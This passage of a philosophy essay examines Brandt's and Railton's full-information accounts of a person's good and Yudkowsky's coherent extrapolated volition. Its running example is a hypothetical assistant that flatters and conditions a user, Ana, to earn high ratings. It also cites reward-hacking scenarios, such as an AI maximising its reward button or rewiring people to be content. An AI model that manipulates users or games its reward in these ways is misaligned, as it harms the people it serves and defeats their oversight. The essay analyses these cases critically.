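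Ana's desire for the quiz is harder to remove. Suppose the assistant introduced the quiz on nights when she was lonely and praised her warmly each time. She can tell herself that praise from a machine is not company, but she has also enjoyed five years of quizzes and will enjoy tonight's. The desire would be inhibited only if that pleasure stopped, and it hasn't. She might study every detail of how the assistant built the habit and still look forward to the quiz at nine o'clock. If so, her desire is rational in Brandt's sense. This answer is not obviously wrong, since someone who took up chess to please her grandfather can still love chess.

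Brandt's procedure assesses desires one at a time, so it does not directly replace Ana's 9 with another rating. The intensities invented earlier now give her a total of 11, and they show roughly how that total could change. If the facts revived her wish to see her friends (6), and she still wasn't seeing them, the total would fall to 5. If they also revived her wish to play the cello well (8), it would fall to −3. Whether her life looks good or bad therefore depends on how many lost desires the facts would bring back, which is much harder to find out than whether she enjoys the quiz.

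Piper reports that Brandt calls a desire subjectively rational if it takes account of the beliefs that the person's own evidence supports, and objectively rational if it takes account of all the available relevant information. Since the assistant chooses what Ana reads, her desires could easily be subjectively but not objectively rational. Reading more widely would help, unless the assistant also controls the information she uses for the test.

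### Different ways to picture the same facts

Brandt's instruction to represent facts in an ideally vivid way assumes that there is such a way. Velleman (1988) objects that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want. The professor can think of his daughter in Boston as a six-hour flight away, think of her as someone he will see five times a year, or picture her waving at an airport gate. These representations are all accurate but may leave him with different feelings about the job. He can't choose between them by vividness, since a sunset over the Pacific and a jam on the freeway are both easy to picture vividly.

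Brandt could reply that the professor should use all of these pictures, in roughly the proportions in which he would meet the things themselves. This would stop a brochure from passing as a fair account of Los Angeles, but it covers only how often things happen, not whether he should picture a day there as he would live it or as a line in a diary. The ban on evaluative language doesn't settle how to present the facts either, because someone could tell Ana that her assistant learned what she enjoys or that it ran thousands of experiments on her, and both descriptions would be factual. The choice may not matter for a strong desire, because any fair presentation would produce the same result. But when a decision is close, Brandt's test probably has no definite answer until someone chooses a presentation, and Brandt gives no value-free rule for choosing one.

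Loeb argues that even when the procedure has a clear outcome, surviving it does not make a desire any better. He finds two intuitions behind full-information theories, and Brandt's account fails the one he calls epistemic, that a person's informed desires improve on her uninformed ones. He blames a causal approach that he finds in all such theories. Brandt's procedure exposes a desire to certain thoughts and counts whatever remains as rational, but thoughts can change a desire without correcting it. Someone who plays her favourite song five hundred times while attending closely to how it was made may never want to hear it again, though she learned nothing after the third time.

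Sennett raises a related difficulty. Drugs and rewards can change both beliefs and desires. Philosophers can explain why evidence has a special status for beliefs, since a drug changes a belief only by disrupting the normal way people form beliefs. Sennett thinks nobody has shown that facts have a similar status for desires, so a behaviourist could just as well conclude that desires are conditioned responses with little connection to reason. Piper similarly concludes that Brandt has found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

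Brandt could give a partial answer. Facts about Los Angeles bear on whether the professor wants to live there because he learns from them what he would be getting, which he can't learn from a pill. This answer, which is close to Sobel's point about tasting ice cream, explains why accurate information matters, but not why the professor's desire should have to withstand the hundredth repetition of something he fully understood the first time.

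### Harmless desires that would not survive

Allan Gibbard, another critic of Brandt, objects that thinking vividly about the facts can destroy a desire that has nothing wrong with it. Hubin makes the same point with someone who wants tripe for dinner. He would lose the desire if he repeatedly and vividly thought about where tripe comes from, but Hubin cannot see what difference that makes to whether he should eat it tonight. In another of Hubin's cases, a person wants to spend her life with someone, but would lose that desire if she knew every thought her partner had ever had, which she never will. Squeamishness or insecurity would destroy these desires, and Hubin sees no reason to expect that the facts would cure those feelings instead.

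In his view, the important question is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it would. He imagines a friend who wants to buy shares in Megamotors, which is about to crash. She shouldn't buy them, because she wants to make money and these shares will lose it. If she knew the facts, she would see this, and her desire for the shares would fade as a result. By contrast, someone who goes off tripe has discovered no such conflict with anything else he wants.

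Hubin also denies that a desire gives someone a reason to act merely because they would have it after confronting the facts. Suppose that vivid facts would make a woman want to skydive for the first time. On his view, she has no reason to go, even if she would enjoy it, unless a desire she already has gives her one. If he is right, the fact that Ana would want her old friends back gives her no reason to see them now unless doing so would serve something she still cares about. The lower totals of 5 and −3 would then describe a hypothetical Ana's life and give the present Ana no reason to change hers.

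Brandt can answer the example of the partner's thoughts, because no public evidence could reveal every thought a person has had, so those thoughts are not available information. But the origin of tripe is public knowledge. He could say that just before dinner is not an appropriate time to think about it, but he would then need to explain why the smoker should think about lungs just before a cigarette. The natural explanation is that smoking does harm and tripe doesn't, but a value-free procedure can't use that explanation. Or he could accept that the desire for tripe is irrational and add that eating it is still rational to a first approximation. This reply is harder to accept because he also proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired".

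Brandt noticed that the difficulty might extend to other desires. In a passage that Piper quotes, he considers a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. People learn both by association, and someone could keep reminding herself that the carols are not the presents that came with them. If a desire were irrational whenever such reminders could conceivably weaken it, nearly every learned desire would be irrational. Brandt therefore counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that the reminders *would* weaken it.

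Piper replies that this is no distinction, since what would happen is as hypothetical as what conceivably could. This seems too quick, because a steel pan could conceivably shatter if someone dropped it, but it wouldn't. Piper's stronger objection is that a strictly empirical test would force Brandt to wait and see which desires fade, when he needs to argue in advance that benevolent ones are rational. Most people would presumably still love their mothers after any number of reminders, but Brandt can't know this from the definition.

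### Harmful desires that would survive

Brandt's definition of relevance produces the opposite problem. Piper argues that it is circular, because information is relevant if it affects a desire, and it affects the desire if it is relevant. Suppose someone craves alcoholic oblivion, and reading about his liver in a medical journal doesn't change the craving. On Brandt's definition, what he read is then irrelevant to whether his desire is rational, and the craving passes the test if no other fact weakens it.

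Piper's example needs correcting, because reading a journal is not the repeated and vivid confrontation that Brandt requires, and the man might still lose his craving if he went through that. "Circular" may also be the wrong word, since a definition by effects can be clear. But the complaint behind it is sound. If the man confronts the facts about his liver and his craving doesn't change, those facts no longer count under the definition, so nobody can accuse him of failing to take them seriously.

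Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who has lost his job, his family and his friends and still can't control his drinking. It would be hard to argue that he has failed to appreciate the facts. Brandt writes that some such desires may resist everything "since they have been so firmly learned at an early age", and he admits that his definition counts them as rational. He calls this implication surprising but, to Sennett's dismay, does not seem troubled by it.

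If an AI system conditions a desire deeply enough, the desire passes the test, whatever the system was for. This should trouble anyone who hopes to use the test on tastes that such a system has trained. The more skilfully a system trains a desire, the less the facts can weaken it, so the most thoroughly trained desires are the most likely to pass. Brandt bars prestige, praise and reward from the procedure because they would bias the result, but he does not bar them from the person's past. Ana's assistant had five years to use all of them. A system that began with a small child would have longer, and would be working at the age when people learn most firmly. Brandt's test lacks Sumner's requirement that a person's standards be her own, which would at least raise a doubt about that child's contentment.

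Brandt has a good answer about the drinker. Even if the craving is rational, drinking may not be, because the man also wants to keep his family and his job, and a fully rational action takes account of all his rational desires. But this answer, like Heathwood's about the dentist, helps little in Ana's case, because she has few other desires to weigh against the trained ones. The procedure could restore some of her other desires, but not if the training was thorough enough to keep them from returning.

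Daniels suggests using more powerful techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. Brandt rules out experts, drugs and conditioning because he fears that the people using them would import their own values. He has a point, because someone would first have to decide, without relying on the test, which desires are clearly mistaken. That person could be the official who is sure that Ana would hate her life.

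A smaller repair would change only the labels. Sennett suggests calling a desire irrational if the facts would alter it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they would have no effect on it. Ana's trained love of quizzes would then probably be non-rational, so the test would no longer endorse it but would not condemn it either. This three-way division fits the evidence better than Brandt's claim that every desire is either rational or irrational, for which he gives almost no argument. But many desires for ordinary pleasures, such as warm baths, would also be non-rational, and "rationally desired" could hardly replace "good" if it left those pleasures out.

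Piper draws a more ambitious alternative from a comparison with John Stuart Mill's view that the higher pleasures are those preferred by people who know both kinds. On what Piper calls the democratic interpretation, these people's choice makes a pleasure higher, while on the elite interpretation, their experience lets them recognize which pleasures already are. Brandt's test allows the same two readings, and he chooses the democratic one, on which a desire is rational simply because it survives confrontation with the facts. On the elite reading, the facts help a person see which of her desires are rational in content, so a desire could survive through sheer conditioning and still be irrational. This would solve the problem of deep conditioning, but it requires a standard for the content of desires, which Brandt set out to avoid. It also makes the test like Enoch's ordinary watch, which is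 worth maintaining because there is a correct time for it to show.

Brandt's best reply is probably to accept the result. If a desire has survived every established fact, pictured as vividly as possible, a critic who still calls it mistaken is relying on his own values. The critic also can't object simply that the desire came from early training, because most people learn to love their families, their language and the food of their childhood that way, and few would want a test that rejected these attachments. But a parent who teaches a child to love the family's cooking usually cares how the child's life goes, and an assistant built to keep her coming back may not. Under Brandt's test, this difference matters only if learning about it would weaken her desire, and thorough training could prevent that.

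## Railton's test: what a fully informed self would want for you

A smoker who still craves cigarettes after taking in all the facts has a rational desire by Brandt's test, but he may wish he didn't have it. The American philosopher Peter Railton based his account of a person's good on wishes like this one, which are about what to want.

Railton set out the account in two 1986 essays, "Facts and Values" and "Moral Realism", both reprinted in his collection *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). The essays concern what he calls non-moral goodness, which covers what is good for a particular person but not what is morally right or beautiful. He acknowledges a debt to Brandt but fears that Brandt would find much of the result "wrong-headed".

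### From A to A+

Railton begins with people's wants, which he compares to tastes. A person's constitution and an object's properties explain why she wants it, just as her constitution and the sugar's explain why sugar tastes sweet to her. But wants are a poor guide to a person's good because they often come from ignorance, confusion or haste, as she may later realize.

He therefore imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A also gains full information about his body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, and about the laws of nature that apply to them. A thus becomes A+, who grasps all this vividly and never errs in choosing means to his ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ found himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer identifies A's *objective interests*, and something is good for A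 if and only if it would satisfy one of them.

A+ also knows what nobody has discovered yet, so by Railton's test cigarettes were bad for smokers even in 1900, when a taste for them might have passed Brandt's test.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach with something familiar, and he craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows that Lonnie is homesick and also dehydrated, a condition travellers often can't detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make the dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even ease the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find these drinks and what would happen if he went without them. Weighing all this, he would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least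 to act in a way that would satisfy such a want.

A+ also ranks A's possible interests, so A's actual wants can be closer to or further from what is best for him. Railton distinguishes *a* good for A from *the* good for A, which is what A+ favours on balance. The comfort of a familiar taste may be a good for Lonnie, even though he shouldn't drink the milk.

### Why the question is about A

Railton's test asks what A+ would want for A because what A+ wants for himself is not a reliable guide to A's good. In the film listings example mentioned earlier, a fully informed person has no wish to look up a starting time. Railton makes the point about knowledge in general. A+ wants no more information because he already has it all, but more information might be very good for A. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose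 informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems. That self's wish for a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

Philosophers call the underlying mistake the conditional fallacy. It consists of defining a fact about a thing as it actually is by what would happen under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact. Giving A full information removes his need for it, so what A+ wants for himself can't show that A needs it. Railton tries to avoid the fallacy by having A+ consider A's situation instead of his own.

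Railton may not avoid the conditional fallacy completely. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), describes a man, A, whose strongest desire is never to become less intelligent, and to die if he does. Full information and good reasoning need not remove this desire, so A+ may share it. If A+ then found himself in A's condition, he would want to die because his intelligence would have declined enormously. That is an absurd conclusion about what is good for A, whose intelligence has not declined.

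The post credits Liz Harman with two repairs. The first holds fixed what A's desire refers to, so that A+ wants only not to fall below *A's* level. In the second, A+ supposes that he is A and always has been, instead of imagining a fall into A's condition. He may use everything he knows, but not the fact that he knows it. For example, he might think that some subject is fascinating, suppose that he has never heard of it, and conclude that he should take a course. A commenter objected that this supposition makes no clear sense, since A's condition includes not being A+. The blogger replied that children at play imagine being someone else every day. Either repair seems to handle the example.

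Railton concedes that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set aside his own present desires, and he compares the problem to surveys that affect the preferences they are supposed to measure. He thinks such interference is a reason for care in making claims about people's interests, but not for general scepticism about them.

Railton's test has a different problem because it asks what A should *want*. Suppose the women near Mahabubnagar could never get clean water. Their informed selves might want them not to long for it, because longing would only make them unhappier. Clean water would still be good for them, but under Railton's wording their good would adjust to what they could get, as the fox's tastes did. His phrase "or to seek" doesn't help, since there is no point in seeking something unobtainable either. A better test would probably ask what A+ would want to *happen* to A, whether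 or not A should want it.

### The facts behind the answer

Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of ordinary facts: his dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new tastes, and the effects and availability of various drinks. He calls these facts the *reduction basis* of Lonnie's interest. The same facts would lead Lonnie-Plus to his answer, so the answer reveals the interest without creating it. Railton therefore avoids the odd claim that milk is bad for Lonnie because an imaginary person disapproves of it.

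Railton draws an analogy with radioactive decay. Suppose anyone who knew the laws of physics and the state of a uranium sample would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay. The physical facts explain why an informed person would choose that number, but her choosing it doesn't explain why the probability is one fifth.

On this picture, A+ resembles Enoch's ordinary watch, which shows a time that does not depend on it. But the analogy with uranium is imperfect, because physicists can identify the facts that govern decay without mentioning an ideal physicist, whereas facts about Lonnie's stomach and tastes don't by themselves determine what is good for him. They amount to an interest only because they would lead an informed Lonnie to want certain things in Lonnie's position.

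Thornton (2005), reviewing *Facts, Values, and Norms*, explains how Railton can accept this without relying on an imaginary person. The claim about A+ is true because of the actual A's dispositions. We describe a wine glass's fragility by what would happen if someone dropped it, but the glass is fragile because of its structure, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, Lonnie has his interests now, whether or not Lonnie-Plus ever exists.

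### Learning from experience

Railton wants value to be real in roughly the way the external world is. It should not depend on anyone's opinion of it, and it should affect people so that they can learn about it. He introduces Tad, a traveller in the same state as Lonnie who happens to want clear liquids. Tad soon perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants matched his interests. Lonnie would not have been helped by convincing himself that milk was the right choice.

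Lonnie can't consult Lonnie-Plus, but he can learn by trial and error. In Railton's story he drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he notices a sign for 7-Up and drinks two lukewarm bottles, and his mood improves within a few hours. He has more that night and wakes up feeling much better. When he falls ill on later trips he looks for 7-Up or something like it, and eventually he comes to want clear drinks and dislike milk at such times, though he may never know why.

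Railton thinks people tend to keep the wants that lead to satisfactory results and lose the others, so their wants drift towards their interests. He calls this the wants/interests mechanism. His main argument for it is evolutionary, since creatures that felt no better when they met their needs would probably have died out. He admits that this argument has only a "breezy plausibility". He also thinks the mechanism extends beyond bodily needs. For example, an undergraduate who expects to become a mathematician may take courses in both mathematics and philosophy and discover that philosophy suits him better.

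If the mechanism exists, people should ordinarily judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and their judgement should improve with experience. Railton doesn't claim to know that these predictions are true, and he expects many failures. Wants can follow interests because they are flexible, but the same flexibility lets them stray, and people can live out a normal life without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests. Culture passes on what earlier generations learned, but it can also instil wants that conflict with people's interests. Railton notes that sugar consumption keeps climbing even in societies that recognize sugar as a health hazard, and he traces this partly to the way production and demand developed together.

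### When an assistant controls the rewards

Railton's mechanism depends on two conditions that Ana's assistant can disrupt. First, what serves her interests must tend to feel better than what doesn't. The assistant praises her after every quiz, so the quizzes feel good whether or not they help her. It also distracts her from loneliness that might otherwise have led her back to her friends. Second, she needs to try different things, but the assistant plans her evenings, so she rarely does anything that could show her what she is missing.

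An AI assistant would have only incomplete control over this feedback. If an assistant comforted Lonnie with every glass of milk, he might enjoy the milk more, but he would still be dehydrated and feel ill. The feedback should therefore be most reliable for bodily needs and least reliable for things like friendship and skill, where the harm comes slowly and has many possible causes. Railton expects the mechanism to become less reliable as the link between an interest and a bad feeling becomes more indirect.

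Ana comes to want whatever feels rewarding. The assistant is also learning, and it shapes what feels rewarding to her according to what earns high ratings. For any participant in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues whose interest lay in repairing a relationship, the pleasure of being flattered reinforced wants that worked against that interest.

An honest assistant could make the feedback work better by telling Lonnie about dehydration before he bought the milk, which would save him several bad trips. But if an assistant aims for high ratings, we can no longer assume that Ana judges her interests better than outsiders do, and we have much less reason to trust her 9.

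The assistant may also have changed what is good for her. Railton defines what is good for a person at a given time by the reduction basis at that time, and he grants that past choices affect this basis, just as they affect someone's weight or income. If Ana would still thrive among her old friends, the assistant has hidden an interest from her, but if she could no longer enjoy their company at all, it may have removed the interest. Ana would probably give the same 9 in both cases.

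### What Ana-Plus would want

Ana-Plus, the fully informed Ana, could tell these cases apart. She knows how the assistant trained Ana, how an evening with the friends would go now, and how long Ana would take to enjoy such evenings again. If the first few visits would be awkward but by spring they would be the best part of Ana's week, Ana-Plus would presumably want her to go. The cello is less clear. Ana was making no progress even when she cared about it, so Ana-Plus might be content for her to give it up. She might also let Ana keep the quiz on some nights. Her verdict would then differ from both the old 3 and the present 9.

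Railton's test also handles deeply trained desires better than Brandt's. Even if no fact weakens Ana's desire for the quiz, Ana-Plus may want her to be free of that desire, because the quiz takes up evenings she could spend better. The same goes for the alcoholic's craving. But Ana-Plus can object to the quiz only if she cares about something else. If Ana ultimately wanted only her quiz and her dramas, and information awakened no other desire, Ana-Plus would want her to carry on.

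It is disputed whether information can give A+, the fully informed version of A, new ultimate desires. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* argues that it can't, since Railton adds only information and skill in choosing means. But then it is hard to see what A+ contributes, because we could say directly that A's good is whatever best fulfils the ultimate desires he already has. A commenter replied that learning a great deal can change what someone ultimately wants, and the blogger reports that Railton gave much the same answer when asked.

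This did not satisfy the blogger, who imagined that learning all the facts about snails happens to give people an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. The facts would cause this desire without justifying it. The commenter suggested accepting that counting grass would then be in our interest, since we have little reason to think our psychology works this way. A+ would also know how strangely the desire arose, and might have other desires that opposed it.

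Sobel offers a better way to distinguish the snail case from the case of Ana's friends. He argues that a desire is more genuinely for its object when accurate information about that object creates or sustains it. If vividly understanding what her friends' company is like revived Ana's wish to see them, she would be responding to what she would get by seeing them. A desire to count grass that came from learning facts about snails would not meet this standard, because those facts don't include what counting grass is like. Railton's broader reading, on which A+ can gain ultimate desires, therefore seems defensible, and it gives Ana-Plus some chance of objecting to what the assistant did.

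Ana-Plus might still endorse an unimpressive life. Railton warns against wishful thinking, because some people may need unappetizing things to flourish. He would rather call a cruel pleasure immoral, or a philistine one aesthetically poor, than insist that it can't be good for anyone. On his view, a life of quizzes could be shallow without being bad for Ana.

### What A+ could justify to A

Ana-Plus's verdict would be of little use to Ana if nobody could give her a reason to accept it. Shemmer raises a more basic objection, that the test excludes much of what we ordinarily think is good for people. He argues that Ana-Plus can reasonably want Ana to have a desire only if Ana could have good reason to adopt it.

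Shemmer first asks why what A+ wants should be good for A. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this doesn't show that cleaning it is good for the neighbour. Making A+ benevolent by definition would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good. He instead requires that the wishes of A+ be reasonable, give a definite answer, and be ones that A could in principle accept without losing his autonomy.

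He then considers four readings of Railton's question. In his example, A dislikes bitter lemonade but is about to drink some, thinking it is gin.

- A+ simply wants A to lose the desire for the drink. But A has no idea that anything is wrong, so his desire would have to vanish for no reason he could understand. Except in an emergency, it is unreasonable to wish this on anyone.
- A+ imagines that A has all the information too. This gives A a reason to change his mind, but it also turns him into A+, when the aim was to keep their interests apart.
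- A+ wants A to change his mind on learning that A+ wants him to. The change would no longer be mysterious, but nothing determines what A+ may reasonably recommend.
- A+ wants this only where he could justify the new desire to A, or to someone A has reason to trust.

Shemmer accepts only the last reading, which is restrictive. A+ can justify not drinking the lemonade, because people can check what is in the glass and A already wants to avoid it. But if A has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and A+ has tried vanilla and prefers it, none of A's goals makes vanilla the better choice. A+ might claim that a mango gives the same delight A once got from an ice cream and wants to repeat, but nobody else can check that the two experiences feel alike. A+ also cannot rely on his own present tastes, because they may change with further experience, and A's good would then change with them.

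Shemmer thinks this conflicts with common sense. He imagines going to the latest Bond film because he wants to see it. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have had a much better evening at a drama. Yet no information available beforehand would have required him to change his mind, so A+ could not reasonably want him to choose the drama. Shemmer concludes that we must either reject Railton's analysis or revise our intuitions and accept that a person's good depends only on his current desires and those he has reason to adopt in light of publicly available information.

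Railton can reply that facts about Lonnie make it true that he needs clear liquids, even if Lonnie-Plus sends no message and no one could persuade him. Shemmer anticipates a similar reply and answers that the imagined process must make sense in its own right, because the theory can't use A's good to explain what A+ wants. This demand is fair, but Railton's wording in *Moral Realism* partly meets it. A+ considers what he would want if he were in A's place, so he needs only ordinary concern for how his own life would go there.

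Shemmer also seems to underestimate what people can learn from evidence. If a friend has correctly predicted his reactions to fifty films, her warning about the Bond film gives him a good reason to choose the drama, even though neither can compare the experiences directly. Sobel points out that travellers sensibly ask locals which restaurants are good. Shemmer would object that such reasons rely on a standing desire for pleasure, when a desire theory is supposed to explain what pleasure is. But most people want to enjoy their evenings, and Railton can count this among their desires without defining pleasure.

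Shemmer's restrictions are more convincing as a rule for anyone who claims to speak for A+. If the assistant tells Ana that her fully informed self would want another hour of quizzes, she should ask for reasons that someone else can check. A record of accurate predictions would not be enough, because the assistant can make its predictions come true by training her to enjoy whatever it offers.

### David and the music festival

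Lonnie's case is easy partly because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) considers intrinsic interests, which are good for someone independently of any other interest. His example is David, who is also miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, although it has only boring news. David doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment, and listening to music is intrinsically good for him. Zhuang asks how we could tell that David-Plus would want David to go, and argues that Railton faces a trilemma.

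Zhuang thinks the account is circular if only David-Plus can tell what is good for David, because David's good then rests on what David thinks is good for him. If we instead infer what is good for him from his present love of music, his good depends on his state of mind, and a realist needs it to be independent of that. The inference would also miss people who have never heard music but would love it. Finally, we could infer it from the fact that David would become a fan if he were fully informed, but Zhuang objects that this gives the actual David no reason to go to the festival, since he may feel nothing for music now and not enjoy himself at all.

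Zhuang doubts that common human interests solve the problem, because music may be good for many people without being good for David. He also rejects the suggestion that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and music is only a means to it, since people usually accept other intrinsic values, such as friendship and justice.

The charge of circularity is the weakest part of his argument. David can be disposed to love the festival without anyone knowing it, just as a uranium sample has a rate of decay even if nobody can work it out. On Railton's account, such dispositions make the claim about David-Plus true, and they need not include any judgement by David about what is good for him.

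Zhuang also demands more independence than Railton claims. Railton claims only that people's interests don't depend on what anyone *believes* about them, and he openly accepts that value exists only because humans do. David's love of music is a fact about his mind, but he could be wrong about it, as people often are about what they will enjoy.

Zhuang's stronger objection is that it's unclear why the tastes of an idealized David should matter to the actual David. Sobel's reply to Enoch partly answers this. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream if he tried it, the ice cream already suits him, and a parent who says "try it, you might like it" gives him a reason that need not feel alien. The same is true of the festival if David, as he is now, would start to enjoy it within an hour.

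The reply doesn't work if David would first need ten years of musical training. Railton's question is about David as he actually is, including his ability to acquire new tastes. If he would be bored all evening, David-Plus has no reason to want him to go, however much David-Plus loves music.

This answer to Zhuang has the uncomfortable consequence that if the assistant has destroyed Ana's ability to enjoy her friends' company, Ana-Plus has little reason to want her to see them and may well agree with Ana's 9. But the earlier Ana's fully informed self might have wanted her never to start using the assistant.

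## Coherent extrapolated volition: informed approval as a goal for an AI system

Ana-Plus judges one woman's life, and Railton never had to explain how to calculate Ana-Plus's verdict. An AI system with power over everyone's future would need a goal that covers billions of people and is exact enough for a machine to pursue. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a system start from humanity's informed wishes.

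He thought simpler goals would go badly wrong. An AI rewarded by a button that users press when it pleases them may fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. If researchers train an AI to make people smile, it may produce vast numbers of tiny smiling faces. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) makes a similar argument about satisfying desires. People's desires are often inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so the easiest way for a very powerful AI to satisfy them might be to rewire everyone to be content lying on the ground. These scenarios assume an AI that takes its goal literally and can do almost anything, but Ana's assistant did something similar on a small scale when it raised her total from −2 to 11.

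Muehlhauser and Helm recommend building on theories like Brandt's and Railton's. They argue that an AI aiming at what people would want on reflection would leave room for moral progress instead of fixing today's values in place. Reflection might also remove contradictions within a person and some disagreements between people. In their example, one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and their desires may converge somewhat if both learn that neither exists. This is optimistic, because losing their faiths wouldn't by itself give the two men a shared goal.

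Giving an AI the goal of satisfying people's informed wishes removes its incentive to rewire them only if the goal refers to people as they were before the AI influenced them. Otherwise, the AI could rewire them first and then consult their informed wishes. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from people as they are when the programmers set the system running. This protects them from being rewired by that system, but not from the influence of any AI assistants they used before it.

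### Replacing false beliefs

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from what he calls their *volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his volition is for B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

In a comment on the post by crazy88 and the co-author, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might work this out for the man who thinks his glass of bleach is water. The AI observes him and builds a model that predicts his decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that he will drink the bleach, so giving him what it predicts he will choose would not help him. The AI therefore separates his basic wants from his beliefs about the world. It then replaces his beliefs with its own, which include the fact that the glass holds bleach,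 and runs the model again. The revised model predicts that he would reject the glass and choose water, so the AI brings him water.

In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the reference site Arbital, the AI also imagines that the person has considered more arguments and understands himself better. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might change his mind if he saw how much bitterness towards their wearers lay behind the wish.

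The 2004 proposal also considers who people wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve and says he wants to protect Steve's victims. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

This could help Ana where Brandt's procedure didn't. Even if no fact weakens her desire for the nightly quiz, she may wish she were someone who kept up with her friends, and the AI could then discount her desire for the quiz. But the assistant may have trained her wishes about herself too. If it taught her to be proud of her quiz scores, becoming more like the person she wants to be could mean playing more quizzes.

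The bleach example also makes wants look easy to separate from beliefs. The man's thirst clearly isn't a belief about the glass, whereas Ana's fondness for the quiz may partly consist in thinking of it as company. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting a consistent set of goals from it would be hard.

Yudkowsky also worries about people who claim to know what others really want. He measures the *distance* of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard it explained. At a medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people who help each other should keep to short distances, because people predict badly and like to interfere. If Fred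 has heard the argument and still disagrees, no politician should claim to be following his volition. This rule would stop the official who says that Ana would hate her life if she understood it.

Yudkowsky does not apply the same rule to a very powerful AI. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him about a fatal wish but grants it when he insists. The example is persuasive about fatal wishes, but it gives much less support for overruling Ana about her evenings, since she can change her mind about those next year.

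### Acting where people agree

The full proposal is based on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people normally form their views around other people, and he doesn't want to extrapolate what each of them would become alone. The AI then looks for *coherence*, or strong agreement among these extrapolated people.

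Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but if each strong wish counted ten times as much as each weak one, the minority would win by 100 to 60.

A wish can carry less force when the AI can't predict where the person's reflection would lead (*spread*), or when the person's wishes contradict each other (*muddle*), as when someone would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken a request for action faster than they weaken a warning. If people's remote future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason to stop people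 from destroying all the cheesecakes.

Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave the choice open. Arbital gives the example of people who agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and let people choose their own toppings. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the system to call a programmer or shut down safely. Arbital adds that if a method found no agreement even about the paperclips, its designers should suspect the method. But they should not keep trying new methods until they like the answer, because after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably have flaws they had failed to notice.

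These rules may not apply at the outset. Yudkowsky calls his proposal an "initial dynamic", meaning that the system first works out what system people would want and may then replace itself with that one. Two days after drafting the rules, he decided that they described a pleasant society better than a starting procedure. If every change to the system needed a compromise, people might never escape the programmers' first mistakes. He therefore wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the procedure completely. This makes early errors easier to correct but weakens the protection that disagreement gives to minorities.

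Agreement is also less reassuring if people got their tastes from the same source. If one company's assistants had trained most people to love nightly quizzes, those people would agree strongly and without muddle. The AI might then treat the desires the company had instilled as humanity's own wishes. Reflection would correct this only if it weakened the trained desires, and it might fail to do so, as in the worry about Ana.

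### A method or a definition

Yudkowsky's proposal resembles an ideal advisor theory, so it may inherit the objections to those theories. crazy88 and the co-author argue that many of these objections are less damaging to it, because it is a method for learning what people value rather than a definition of their good. For example, if a person's idealized selves from different years disagree, the AI could let them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. The writers doubt that this process could define someone's good, but they say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew the result.

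This seems right about small errors and occasional gaps, but it is less convincing if the method is biased. They acknowledge that an idealized self, used to a far better life, might judge that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. A method that made this mistake about everyone would be dangerous even though nobody offered it as a definition.

In his comment on their post, Yudkowsky emphasized that programmers need something a computer could in principle calculate. He gave the example of people writing a chess program, who aren't helped by being told that it should make wise, well-informed moves. They need a test that a computer can apply to a position to tell whether a player has won. A program with unlimited computing power could then search every line of play, and one with limited power could approximate that search. To him, adding true beliefs to a model of a person and running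 it for longer looks like something a computer could also calculate in principle.

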